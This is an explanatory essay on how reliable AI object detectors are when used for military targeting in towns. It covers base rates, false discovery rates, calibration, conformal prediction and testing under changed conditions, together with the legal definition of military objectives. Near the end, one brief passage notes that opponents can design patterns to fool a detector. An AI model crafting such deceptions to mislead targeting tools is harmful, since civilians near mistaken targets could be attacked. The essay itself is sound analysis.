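# Reliability of AI perception where civilian and military objects are close together, and the operator's duty to limit its use

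## Recognition tools, mixed settings and the operator's decision

A perception tool is software that detects or classifies objects in images, video, radar or other sensor data. Armed forces use such tools to find vehicles, aircraft, buildings and people, mainly because their satellites and drones collect far more imagery than analysts can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, illustrates the scale. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

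The operator is the armed force or commander who decides where, when and how to use a recognition tool. Suppose a tool found nearly every tank among trees and on open ground at a test range, and the operator now wants to use it over a town. The town is a mixed setting, where civilian and military objects are close together or look alike, and a wrong label can lead to an attack on a bus or a home. May the operator use the tool there, and if so, for what?

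Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, use a definition from an international standard, under which a system is reliable if it functions as intended for a given time in a given environment. The result from the range therefore does not establish that the tool is reliable in a new environment. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, add that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits usually matter more. A limit of use is an operator's restriction on where a tool is used, for what purpose or in what role. For example, an operator might confine it to open country, or use it over the town only to suggest where an analyst should look.

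### From pixels to a label and a score

Most current detectors are neural networks, programs whose internal settings developers adjust, example by example, until the outputs agree with labels people supplied. The examples are images on which annotators have drawn a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object and labelled it. According to *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026), four numbers define a box, either the coordinates of two opposite corners or the coordinates of the centre with a width and a height. After training, the model predicts boxes on new images and gives each a class label and a confidence score. Testers check the position of a predicted box by "intersection over union", the area it shares with the annotator's box divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

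*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of detector. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a single network that predicts boxes and class probabilities from the full image in one pass, fast enough for live video. DETR ("detection transformer") predicts all the objects in an image as a set, and uses each object's surroundings to help classify it.

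Neither kind of tool can give a label that its designers left out. Liezenga and colleagues wanted to see how models trained on civilian data performed on military footage, so they merged battle tanks, howitzers, cars and vans into one class, "vehicle". They also put ambulances in that class, although one of the public training sets had labelled them separately. This suited their experiment, but a tool with these classes could score perfectly and still not help an operator tell a tank from a delivery van. The list of classes is therefore one of the first things to read in any test report.

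*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1, as the degree to which an object matches patterns observed before, and as an imperfect guide to the case at hand. Users can mistake the score for the probability that the label is right. A machine-learning detector identifies a missile by its resemblance to the thousands or millions of "missiles" in its training data, and a length of pipe on a flatbed truck may resemble them too.

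A tool is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the labels it scores at 0.9 are correct. A tool that is well calibrated on a test range can be poorly calibrated in a town because of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test the tool and the data it processes in use. Holland Michel notes that even a subtle change in how a sensor collects data can cause errors.

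Someone must also set the threshold, the score above which the tool marks an object as a nomination, that is, as a possible target. Researchers commonly rate detectors by mean average precision, which they compute over a whole range of thresholds. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that users must pick one fixed value in deployment, such as 0.5, and that their choice determines how many detections are discarded. A lower threshold makes the tool nominate more of the real military objects, but also more civilian ones. The effect can differ from class to class. *Aircraft Detection in Satellite Imagery using Deep Learning Object Detectors* (2026), which covers military and civilian aircraft, plots separate curves for different types. A detector's mean average precision is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves at the threshold a unit uses.

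### One object, from image to attack

Suppose a drone films a covered lorry beside a row of shops. The detector draws a box around it, labels it "military truck" and gives it a score of 0.83. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the lorry becomes a nomination. In Maven Smart System, the main AI-enabled targeting platform of the US armed forces, it would appear in a yellow box on a map that also shows information from other sensors. A reviewer, the person who checks an individual output before anyone acts on it, then looks at the footage and accepts or rejects the label.

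If the lorry is accepted as a target, the remaining steps can follow on the same screen. According to CSIS, the user selects the detected object and compares nearby weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects through the sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says this work used to involve eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The change saves time but also removes some of the chances for a second person to look at the lorry afresh.

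Analysts can seek other evidence after they receive an image and before a decision is made. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss gives the example of a blurry image that leads analysts to request electronic intelligence, so that they can compare emissions from the same coordinates with known military radars. A radar signal can also prompt a request for imagery, which then reveals a large apartment complex nearby. Such analysis serves the duty to verify, which requires doing everything feasible to confirm that a target is a military objective. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* locates this duty chiefly in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

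A label seldom leads to an attack as directly as it does in the lorry example. Blanchard and Bruun condense published military doctrine into a cycle of setting goals, identifying targets and choosing means, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. They stress that these phases often overlap or run in both directions. A label from one drone flight may enter a target list long before any attack, and the commander who approves the strike may never see the original image.

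The meaning of an output can also change between detection and approval. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a scenario in which a camera system detects a vehicle and tracks it across a map. The user asks whether it is now an eligible target. An AI assistant predicts an area where an attack would meet the rules of engagement, and later a second assistant reports that a hostile convoy has passed the designated coordinates and is now a "valid target". The user verifies this and approves. The output starts as a description of an object and its position and ends as something close to a legal conclusion, although the only new fact in the report is that the convoy has passed those coordinates.

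### A detector, a platform and a weapon

The same recognition software can be part of different systems. On its own, a detector draws boxes on images. Automated Target Recognition, a component of the Maven programme, is one example. Analysts can use this kind of software for simple tasks such as counting vehicles. If it then mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the immediate result is a wrong count.

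A platform such as Maven Smart System takes in those detections along with other data. The version that US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 data sources, and the platform can also rank the aircraft or other assets available for a strike. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a human then makes. Errors can come from any of the data sources or from how the software combines them, so a good test result for the detector covers only part of the platform.

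When a weapon selects its own target, no person reviews the choice before it attacks. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) takes the most common definition of such weapons from a US Department of Defense directive, which covers systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention by the person running them. Wood and colleagues mention the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile, which can lock on to fixed targets by itself in an emergency, and a Ukrainian "last mile" module that steers a drone to its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. According to Blanchard and Bruun, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That protection is weaker if the person is prone to automation bias, the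 tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

The same equipment can switch between these roles. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. The Ukrainian module changes the drone's role when the link fails. An operator who has approved a tool on the understanding that someone will check its output therefore needs to know under what conditions the checking stops.

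A tool's role also determines how much error is tolerable. Wood and colleagues observe that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool may make the same mistakes, and the stakes differ only because of what people do with the output. For example, a false alarm rate that is a nuisance to an analyst counting lorries could be disastrous in a missile.

### Appearance and legal status

Even a very good camera image cannot by itself establish whether the lorry is a military objective, because the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, does not define military objectives by appearance alone. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I defines a military objective as an object that by its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances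 at the time. Every other object is a civilian object.

A battle tank's appearance is strong evidence that it is a military objective, because its nature is military, but appearance is much less informative for most things in a town. Holland Michel writes that size, shape and speed are measurable but their meaning has no absolute mathematical definition, and one of his examples is the difference between a "military truck" and a "medical truck". The label "truck" is correct both for an army-pattern lorry delivering flour for a relief agency and for a private pickup carrying mortar rounds. Similarly, a detector may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom it would be illegal to attack because he is wounded and out of the fight.

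A building's legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. A detector that recognises a school cannot determine from the roof whether a headquarters has moved into the classrooms or out again. Even hospitals can lose their protection if a party uses them to commit acts harmful to the enemy, but that loss does not by itself permit an attack. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* explains that each case still requires a separate legal assessment, covering the conditions in the definition and the duties of proportionality and precaution.

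Power stations, bridges and other objects with both civilian and military functions are often called "dual-use", but the law has no such category. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, quoted in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), states that these objects "are either military objectives or they are not". Lawyers who agree on this still disagree about its consequences. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), emphasise the word "purpose" in the definition of a military objective. On their reading, an object can qualify because of its intended future use, even before any military use, although they warn against presuming that any such object is a lawful target. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, argue that decades of attacks on dual-use objects have blurred the line between civilian and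 military and placed civilians at great risk.

The facts that determine whether an object is a military objective are mostly absent from its image. Alcala and Nasu point out that the same 3D printer can make prosthetic limbs or fighter jet parts, depending on the file loaded. They also describe a server that holds military satellite pictures. If copies exist elsewhere, destroying the server might bring no definite advantage, and then it would not be a military objective despite its contents. In its comments on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC concludes that technical indicators cannot replace human judgement about whether a person or object is a lawful target, and that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to be enough.

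### Four sources of error

An attack on a civilian object can result from four separate faults, and a better detector cures only one of them.

Most tests measure whether the detector misreads the image, for example by mistaking a bus for a troop carrier or missing a civilian car parked behind a wall. If a sensor cannot pick up hidden objects, an empty image does not prove that nothing is there.

Outdated records mislead people even when every detector works. Target lists, maps and registers of protected sites describe a place as it was when somebody last checked it. A former barracks may have housed families for years, but a sharp, recent image of it will look much the same as the old one.

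A wrong-location error is a correct identification with incorrect coordinates. Satellite positioning has a margin of error. Holland Michel cites a Human Rights Watch investigation into the early stages of the Iraq war, when the coordinates that US forces often used for strikes were accurate only to a radius of 100 metres. An error of that size may waste a missile in open desert, but in a dense town a circle with that radius contains many buildings.

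The remaining fault is wrongly inferring a person's status from their appearance. The software or the analyst correctly detects that a man is carrying a weapon, then classifies him as a fighter, when he may be a police officer or a hunter.

Different faults need different checks. A second sensor may expose a misread image, but it will confirm an outdated record if it shows the same unchanged building. The date of the entry and recent information about who uses the building help reveal that the record is outdated. One fault can also lead to another. Once a reviewer has accepted a false label, it can enter a database, where the next analyst will see it as an established record. Holland Michel warns of such "cascading errors" where the steps towards an attack follow each other quickly and are tightly linked.

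### How testers express error

Discussions of how often a tool is wrong commonly use four measures, which are easy to confuse because each is a proportion of a different group of objects.

| Measure | Group of objects | Share of that group |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | All real military objects | Those that the tool marks as military |
| False alarm rate | All civilian objects | Those that the tool wrongly marks as military |
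| False discovery rate | All of the tool's nominations | Those that are in fact civilian |
| Base rate | All objects in the area | Those that are military |

Computer scientists call the detection rate "recall" and the share of nominations that are correct "precision". The false discovery rate is the share of nominations that are wrong. This is the relevant figure for someone reviewing a nomination, and it can be high even when the false alarm rate is low, if civilian objects greatly outnumber military ones.

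Testers can calculate these rates only if they know what each object really was. On a range they know, because the organisers put the vehicles there. In a contested town nobody has a list of what each object was, and an annotator who labels the footage afterwards can judge each object only by its appearance. A test that relies on those labels can reveal misread images, but it usually won't detect errors caused by an old record, a wrong coordinate or a mistaken judgement about how an object is used.

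## What an error rate means where civilian objects outnumber military ones

The false discovery rate depends on the base rate as well as on the tool, so it can change greatly when the operator uses the same tool in a new place.

A hypothetical tool correctly nominates 90% of military objects as targets and wrongly nominates 5% of civilian ones. In an area with 100 military and 100 civilian objects, it nominates 90 military objects and 5 civilian ones, so about 5% of its 95 nominations are wrong. In a town with 100 military and 9,900 civilian objects, it again nominates 90 military objects, but it also nominates 495 civilian ones. About 85% of its 585 nominations are now wrong, although neither of its rates has changed.

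To write this as a formula, let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate. Out of every *N* objects, the tool rightly nominates *dbN* and wrongly nominates *f*(1 − *b*)*N*. Dividing the wrong nominations by all nominations removes *N*:

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, uses the same expression for systems that screen whole populations for suspects, and also gives it as odds, which are easier to work with. The odds that a nomination is right equal the likelihood ratio, *d*/*f*, multiplied by the ratio of military to civilian objects. Here the likelihood ratio is 18, because the tool is 18 times as likely to nominate a given military object as a given civilian one. The odds that a nomination is right are therefore 18 to 1 in the first area and 18 to 99 in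 the town.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a paper on predicting violent crime by released defendants, calculates the likelihood ratio (the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate) needed at each base rate. When 1% of cases are real, the ratio must be at least 99 for half of the flags to be right, and at least 891 for nine in ten to be right. For a tool that detects 90% of military objects, a ratio of 891 means a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000, fifty times lower than the 5% in the example. Improving detection hardly helps. If the tool found all 100 military objects in the town but kept its 5% false alarm rate, 495 of its 595 nominations would still be wrong.

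Accuracy, the share of all objects that the tool labels correctly, is misleading here. It rises from 92.5% in the first area to 95% in the town because most objects in the town are civilian and the tool ignores most of them. A tool that never nominated anything would be 99% accurate there. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracy between samples is generally not meaningful when the condition is more common in one than in the other.

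People often overlook the base rate even when they know it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. But because only 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of women who test positive once have it.

The example assumes a 5% false alarm rate in both places, but the rate is probably higher in a town, which may contain more canvas-covered lorries, construction machines and other civilian objects that resemble military ones. Measuring the real rate requires trials in comparable places.

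### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong nominations and passes all the right ones. In the town, the commander would then receive 99 wrong nominations and 90 right ones, so more than half of the nominated objects would still be civilian. A second reviewer with the same skill would cut the 99 to about 20, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent.

That condition often fails. For example, 300 of the 495 wrong nominations might be vehicles at a bus depot that an old register still lists as an army depot, where the software raises the score of anything parked. A reviewer who checks the nominations against the same register will confirm all 300. Rejecting 80% of the other 195 leaves 39, so 339 wrong nominations go forward instead of 99. A second reviewer with the same register would still leave about 308. Recent information about who uses the depot could remove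 all 300 at once, provided it does not come from the register.

A reviewer's 80% can also change with the mix of items they review. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that as real items became more common, people wrongly accepted more negative items and missed fewer real ones. A reviewer who has practised on mostly correct nominations may therefore behave differently in the town.

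### The threshold trade-off

Raising the threshold trades false alarms for missed military objects. The table shows four invented settings of the same tool in the town.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Right nominations | Wrong nominations | Military objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 15% | 98 | 1,485 | 2 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 10 |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 60 | about 50 | 40 |
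| Very high | 30% | 0.05% | 30 | about 5 | 70 |

At the highest setting, about six in seven nominations are right, but the tool misses 70 of the 100 military objects. In Pollanen's model of screening, false alarms eventually fall faster than detections as the threshold rises, so the few remaining flags become very reliable. He adds that this improvement can slow or stall over the middle range, where a system still finds a useful number of targets. Real tools may do worse than the model. A former army lorry that now delivers furniture may score as high as one still in service, and no threshold would then separate the two.

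An operator also can't assume that a threshold tuned on familiar data will produce the same error rates in changed conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues tuned a detector's thresholds on one set of driving images and tested it on another. At the chosen thresholds, most of the detector's errors were missed objects.

### How much confidence an attack requires

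Choosing a row of the table means deciding how bad each kind of error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard rule, which is to take the action with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that an object is military, *W* the cost of attacking a civilian object and *M* the cost of leaving a military one alone. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding back has an expected cost of *pM*. Attacking is the cheaper action only if

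*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

The confidence required that an object is military before attacking it depends only on how bad a wrong attack is relative to a missed target. If the two are equally bad, the required confidence is 50%. If a wrong attack is 9 times as bad, the required confidence is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99%.

Elkan warns that people often measure losses against inconsistent baselines. If the lorry will still be there tomorrow, holding back should be counted as a day's delay, not as the loss of the lorry's whole military value. Losses can also differ from case to case. In his example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment loses more when the amount is larger. Likewise, an attack on a full bus is far worse than one on an empty van, so requiring the same confidence level for every nomination is hard to defend.

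In the town, an average nomination has a 15% chance of being right, or 48% after the reviewer has approved it. If the commander requires 90%, someone has to find further evidence that is about ten times as likely to be found for a military object as for a civilian one. That evidence must also be independent of what the tool and the reviewer have already used.

A commander can usually ask for another look as well. Suppose a missed target counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrong attack as 9 and the delay as half a unit, and a second look would settle whether the object is military. Attacking at once is then best only above about 94% confidence that it is military, and leaving it alone is best only below 50%. Between those figures, it is better to look again. Without the option of a second look, the threshold for attacking would be 90%.

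### Why the score must be calibrated

The decision rule needs a probability, but the tool gives a confidence score. Suppose that objects with a score of 0.95 are military only 60% of the time. A commander who requires a 90% probability that the object is military, and who reads the score as that probability, will attack. With the values assigned above to each error, the expected loss from attacking is 3.6 units, compared with 0.6 from holding back.

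Flores and colleagues show that the score need not be accurate at every value. If the commander's cut-off is 90%, objects scoring above 0.9 must be military more than 90% of the time, and objects scoring below 0.9 must be military no more than 90% of the time. But a calibrated tool is not necessarily useful. If 1% of the objects in a town were military, a tool that gave every object a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell military objects from civilian ones.

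A change in base rate is enough to make a well-calibrated tool's scores wrong. Elkan derives a correction for this. If developers calibrated the tool where half the objects were military, a score of 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1 that an object was military. In the town, where 1 object in 100 is military, the correction reduces those odds to 19 to 99, or a probability of 16%. The uncorrected score would have to be about 0.999 for the probability there to be 90%. The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed and that military and civilian objects each look the same as before, which may not be true of a town.

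Such a correction makes the stated probabilities more accurate, but it does not help the tool tell military lorries from civilian ones. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps objects in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at the corresponding threshold. Improving the ratio takes better images, a better model or another source of information.

Changes in the images themselves are harder to correct. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders (the part of a network that turns a picture into numbers for a classifier) on civilian satellite and aerial images. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy on the classification tasks fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest. Some loss was inevitable, since the heaviest cloud covered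 the whole image. More worryingly, confidence did not fall to match, and almost every model became overconfident. Temperature scaling, a common remedy that rescales the scores, made essentially no difference in cloud when its scaling factor was fitted to clean images.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in detectors for self-driving vehicles, where standard recalibration helps on familiar data but does not adapt to changed conditions. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), the mismatch between confidence and accuracy can also vary by class, object size and region. A tool might be overconfident about small, distant vans but well calibrated for large, nearby tanks, and an average over both would hide the overconfidence.

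### How many examples a claim needs

The town example required a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000. A tester can state with 95% confidence that a tool's rate is below this if the tool produces no false alarms on about 3,000 independent civilian examples. A tool with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have a 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, chance of passing that test, and a worse tool would have a smaller chance.

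Medical researchers know this as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of *n* patients has a side effect, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit for its probability is about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes about 4.6, so the tester needs roughly 4,600 examples without a false alarm. A single false alarm raises the requirement at 95% confidence to about 4,700 examples.

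The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. If the 3,000 civilian examples include only 60 ambulances, a test with no false alarms puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate for ambulances at about 5%. Testers should also check how thoroughly errors were looked for, as the guidance on adverse effects recommends for harm, because if an annotator mislabels a civilian lorry as military, the tool's false alarm will be recorded as a success.

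Independence between test images is the difficult requirement to meet. A drone filming at 30 frames a second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they may show only a dozen vehicles. If the tool recognises a red van in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next, so the second frame adds almost no evidence. Suppose a test has 3,000 images but only 300 vehicles, each photographed ten times, and the tool is either right or wrong about all ten. The test then has only 300 independent examples, and a perfect result supports an error-rate limit no lower than 1 in 100. By Pollanen's rough formula for observations over time, a year of daily observations that stay correlated for about 30 days is worth only about six independent ones. Images that share a street, season, sensor or camera angle can also repeat much of the same information.

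The limit also applies only to the kind of place where the test images were taken. Three thousand error-free results on a motorway at noon give no limit for a crowded market at dusk, and more motorway images would tighten only the motorway limit. The same problem arises if developers use the test images to adjust the threshold, because those images are then no longer a fair sample of what the tool will process in use.

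### Letting the tool abstain

Some tools can withhold a label when their confidence is low and pass the object to a person, which is called abstention or selective classification. Testers measure the share of objects that the tool still labels and its accuracy on that share. Abstention works well if the tool's errors are concentrated among objects with low confidence scores.

In the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank as the images got worse. Under severe corruption it disappeared, and for some overconfident models accuracy fell slightly. Abstention cannot catch errors that the tool makes with high confidence. The researchers suggest using other warning signs, such as how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. They leave open whether this would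 produce better calibrated predictions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels, such as "military", "civilian" or both, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds for any model, and a raw confidence score does not provide one.

A simple version needs a collection of labelled examples that developers did not use for training. For each example, the tester calculates a misfit, such as 1 minus the score the tool gave the true label. With 999 examples and a target of 90%, the tester sorts the misfits and takes the 900th smallest as the cut-off. For a new object, the set includes every label whose misfit is no greater than the cut-off. Suppose the new object is effectively another draw from the same collection, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Its true label's misfit is then equally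 likely to take any of 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900.

Detectors need a more complex version of these guarantees because they first decide which boxes to keep and then how to locate and label them. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* extends the guarantees to this two-step process, with a separate adjustable parameter for each decision.

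*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows how easily users can misread the guarantee, which holds on average over all cases, not for each class. In a test on seven skin conditions, the prediction sets met the overall target but contained the correct answer too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more often than required for common moles. The hypothetical tool in the town has the same problem. It labels 95% of all objects correctly, so its single labels satisfy a 90% guarantee, even though 85% of its nominations are wrong.

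With two classes, prediction sets may not help much. Mehrtens and colleagues note that a tool can achieve 90% coverage by answering "both" in 90% of cases and giving only the wrong label in the other 10%, which makes every definite answer false. They therefore advise against treating a one-label set as a sign that the answer is reliable, and recommend methods designed for selective classification instead.

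The guarantee also fails when the new data and the calibration data are not exchangeable. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from three clinics and tested it on images from two others, where coverage fell below the target. Coverage also fell short when they kept the original clinics but changed the proportion of tumour images. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage there. An operator who moves a tool into a town faces both changes at once, since the images come from a new setting and a different proportion of them show civilian objects.

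A related method is designed to limit the false discovery rate itself. It compares each candidate's score with labelled examples and selects a group in which, on average, no more than a chosen share should be wrong. In *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, Choi (2026) studies its use in choosing promising molecules to test in a laboratory. Choi shows that one common version, set to 10%, can produce a rate approaching 40% if non-targets made up 20% of the labelled examples but make up 80% of the new candidates.

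Comparing candidates only with labelled non-targets avoids this dependence on proportions, but it takes many examples. A civilian object has a 1-in-200 chance of outscoring all of 199 labelled civilian objects, so about 50 of the town's 9,900 could do it by chance. To keep errors to 10%, the method would have to select at least 500 objects or none, and only 100 are military. Choi calculates that at a base rate of 1% the method needs at least 900 labelled non-targets to have a chance of finding nearly all the targets. It also requires that non-targets score alike in both places. A labelled random sample from the new place removes that requirement, but in a contested town somebody would have to establish what each sampled object is, including those that are hard to reach, since a sample of only the easy ones would not be random.

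### The missing inputs

All of these calculations need a base rate, which no formula can produce from the tool's output alone. Estimates based on the number of nominations are very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false alarm rate. In the town, the tool nominates 5.85% of all objects, which implies a base rate of 1% if the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 5%. With the same detection rate, the implied base rate is 0.4% if the false alarm rate is 5.5%, and 1.6% if it is 4.5%. An error of half a percentage point in either direction can therefore put the estimated number of military objects as low as about 40 or as high as about 160. Base rates also change when a convoy leaves or families return. It is more cautious to repeat the calculation over a plausible range of base rates. For the example tool, the false discovery rate is 92% at a base rate of 0.5% and 51% at a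 base rate of 5%.

The seriousness of each of the two errors is a matter of judgement, and the law does not reduce it to a number. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argues in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that no fixed threshold of certainty applies to an attack. He thinks an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable, but less when a mistake would put civilians at greater risk. He would also discount the target's value by the chance that the attack fails or brings no real advantage.

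This resembles the rule that weighs how bad each kind of error would be, but the two can give different answers. If a commander considered missing a missile launcher nine times as bad as a wrong attack, that rule would favour attacking at any confidence above 10%. That is hard to reconcile with the US manual that Schmitt discusses, which requires commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective.

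## Controlled tests on satellite and drone images

In a controlled test, researchers change one condition at a time and record how a perception tool's errors change. They might photograph the same vehicles from another angle, or add haze to images the tool has already processed. They know what each object is, but the test contains only the streets, vehicles and weather they thought to include.

### Changes of angle, sensor and weather

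A missile launcher's wheels, cab and launch tube are visible from the side, but from directly overhead it is a long rectangle, much like a removal van. A tool trained on side views relies on features that an overhead image does not contain. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, an experimental Air Force tool trained to find a missile from an oblique angle was right only about 25% of the time from nearly overhead, while reporting 90% confidence.

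Older benchmarks involved much smaller changes between training and test images. MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s, was the usual test for radar recognition for years. In its standard version, researchers train a classifier on views from 17 degrees above the ground and test it on views from 15 degrees. A high score on that test is weak evidence that a tool will perform well from a very different angle.

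Changing the sensor can remove details that distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a 7-metre vehicle is about 23 pixels long. With one-metre pixels it is 7 pixels long, which is too few to show a gun barrel or the windows of a minibus. A thermal camera records differences in heat, so an engine may stand out while the red cross that marks an ambulance as protected blends into the panel around it.

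Cloud, blur and sensor noise are the easiest changes to test because a program can add them to existing images in graded amounts, as Lehmann and colleagues did. Testing changes of terrain and season usually requires new images.

Test reports often give the result as a fall in accuracy, so an operator cannot tell which kind of error has increased. For example, two hypothetical tools might each be tested on 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles. In clear weather, both find 90 of the military vehicles and wrongly mark 5 of the civilian ones as military, which makes them 92.5% accurate. In haze, the first tool finds only 60 military vehicles and still marks 5 civilian ones, while the second still finds 90 but marks 35 civilian ones. Both are now 77.5% accurate. In a town with 100 military and 9,900 civilian objects, however, the same error rates would lead the first tool to wrongly mark 495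 civilian objects as military and the second 3,465.

Knowing which answers changed also helps readers judge whether a difference is due to chance. Suppose a tool recognises 180 of 200 vehicles in clear images and 170 of the same 200 in haze. If it missed ten of the original 180 in haze and recognised no new ones, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because ten coin tosses all land the same way only about once in 500 attempts. If it missed 25 of the 180 and recognised 15 new ones, the net loss is the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a report gives only the two totals.

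### Learning the background instead of the object

During training, a neural network learns to use any feature that helps it predict the labels, whether or not the feature belongs to the object. If a training set had 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, with 950 of the military ones on bare earth and 950 of the civilian ones on asphalt, a network could get 95% of the labels right using only the ground. It would also score about 95% on new images from the same sites.

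In the town, such a tool would miss all 100 military vehicles if they were parked on asphalt. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles as military if a tenth of them were parked on building sites or in unpaved yards.

MSTAR has a version of this flaw. Its training and test images of a given vehicle show much of the same ground, so a classifier can use the ground to identify the type of vehicle. Video has the same problem if testers divide frames at random. Neighbouring frames of the same lorry in the same street then end up in both sets, and the tool can score well by recognising the street. Keeping all images of a given place in the same set prevents this.

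More directly, testers can paste a vehicle onto a different background and see whether the label changes, or erase the vehicle and see whether the tool still reports one. Pasting can leave visible edges that affect the result, so a good test also includes vehicles pasted back onto their original background.

A building inside a barracks fence is more likely to be military than one beside a supermarket, so a tool that takes surroundings into account will usually make fewer errors overall. The remaining errors will be concentrated among objects with misleading surroundings, such as a school beside a base or an ambulance at a checkpoint.

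An average can hide those errors almost completely. The table shows invented results for a tool that relies heavily on context.

| Object | Among military objects | Among civilian objects |
|---|---|---|
| Military object | 96% marked as military | 55% marked as military |
| Civilian object | 40% marked as military | 1% marked as military |

If only 2% of the civilian objects in the test stand among military ones, the overall false alarm rate is about 1.8%, even though the rate for those objects, such as a school beside a base, is 40%. An operator in a mixed setting needs the rate for such objects, and the test can measure it only if it includes enough of them.

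### Camouflage, decoys and deliberate deception

Camouflage mainly lowers the detection rate, because it hides the features that a tool has learned. Developers can respond by adding camouflaged vehicles to the training data. But if the camouflage makes a military lorry look like a civilian one, this teaches the tool that ordinary-looking lorries may be military. If the new training raised the detection rate from 90% to 95% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the tool would find five more military objects in the town and nominate 99 more civilian ones. A test that used only camouflaged military vehicles would measure the higher detection rate but not the additional false alarms.

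Decoys cause a different error. A tool that labels an inflatable launcher as a launcher has matched the shape correctly, but an attack would destroy no real launcher and would still endanger people in nearby homes. Testers have to decide beforehand how to score such an answer. If the reference labels are only "military" and "civilian", they may count it as correct.

An opponent can also design patterns or objects to mislead a particular detector. Tests with random noise do not measure this danger. If a tool fails on 2% of the combinations of paint, angle and light in a random test, an opponent who finds one of those combinations and can reproduce it may make the tool fail nearly every time.

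### A second model as a check

Images of military equipment are scarce. HotHardware notes that developers of self-driving cars have plenty of road images, while Chinese or Russian missiles are difficult to photograph. One response is "zero-shot" recognition, in which a model trained on general images looks for an object from a written description, without training examples of the specific military type.

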